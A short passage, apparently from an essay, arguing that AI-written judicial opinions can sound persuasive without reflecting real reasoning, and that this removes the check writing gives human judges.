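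Testing helps less when a model writes the whole opinion. People accept a court's authority partly because its opinion records the reasoning that led from the law and the facts to the result. Grimmelman and colleagues argue that models break this connection, since they can produce persuasive legal prose without doing the reasoning. They don't claim that judging is essentially human, and they are more optimistic about other legal work, such as drafting contracts under supervision. A judge who signs an opinion that a model wrote answers for it, as Sparrow and Flenady require, but the losing side may still be reading reasons that had nothing to do with the decision.

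Human judges may also sometimes pick a winner first and look for reasons afterwards, but writing the opinion tests their choice. Judges report that an opinion occasionally "won't write" because the argument fails when they try to write it out, and they change their vote. A model that can write a convincing opinion for either side would remove that check.
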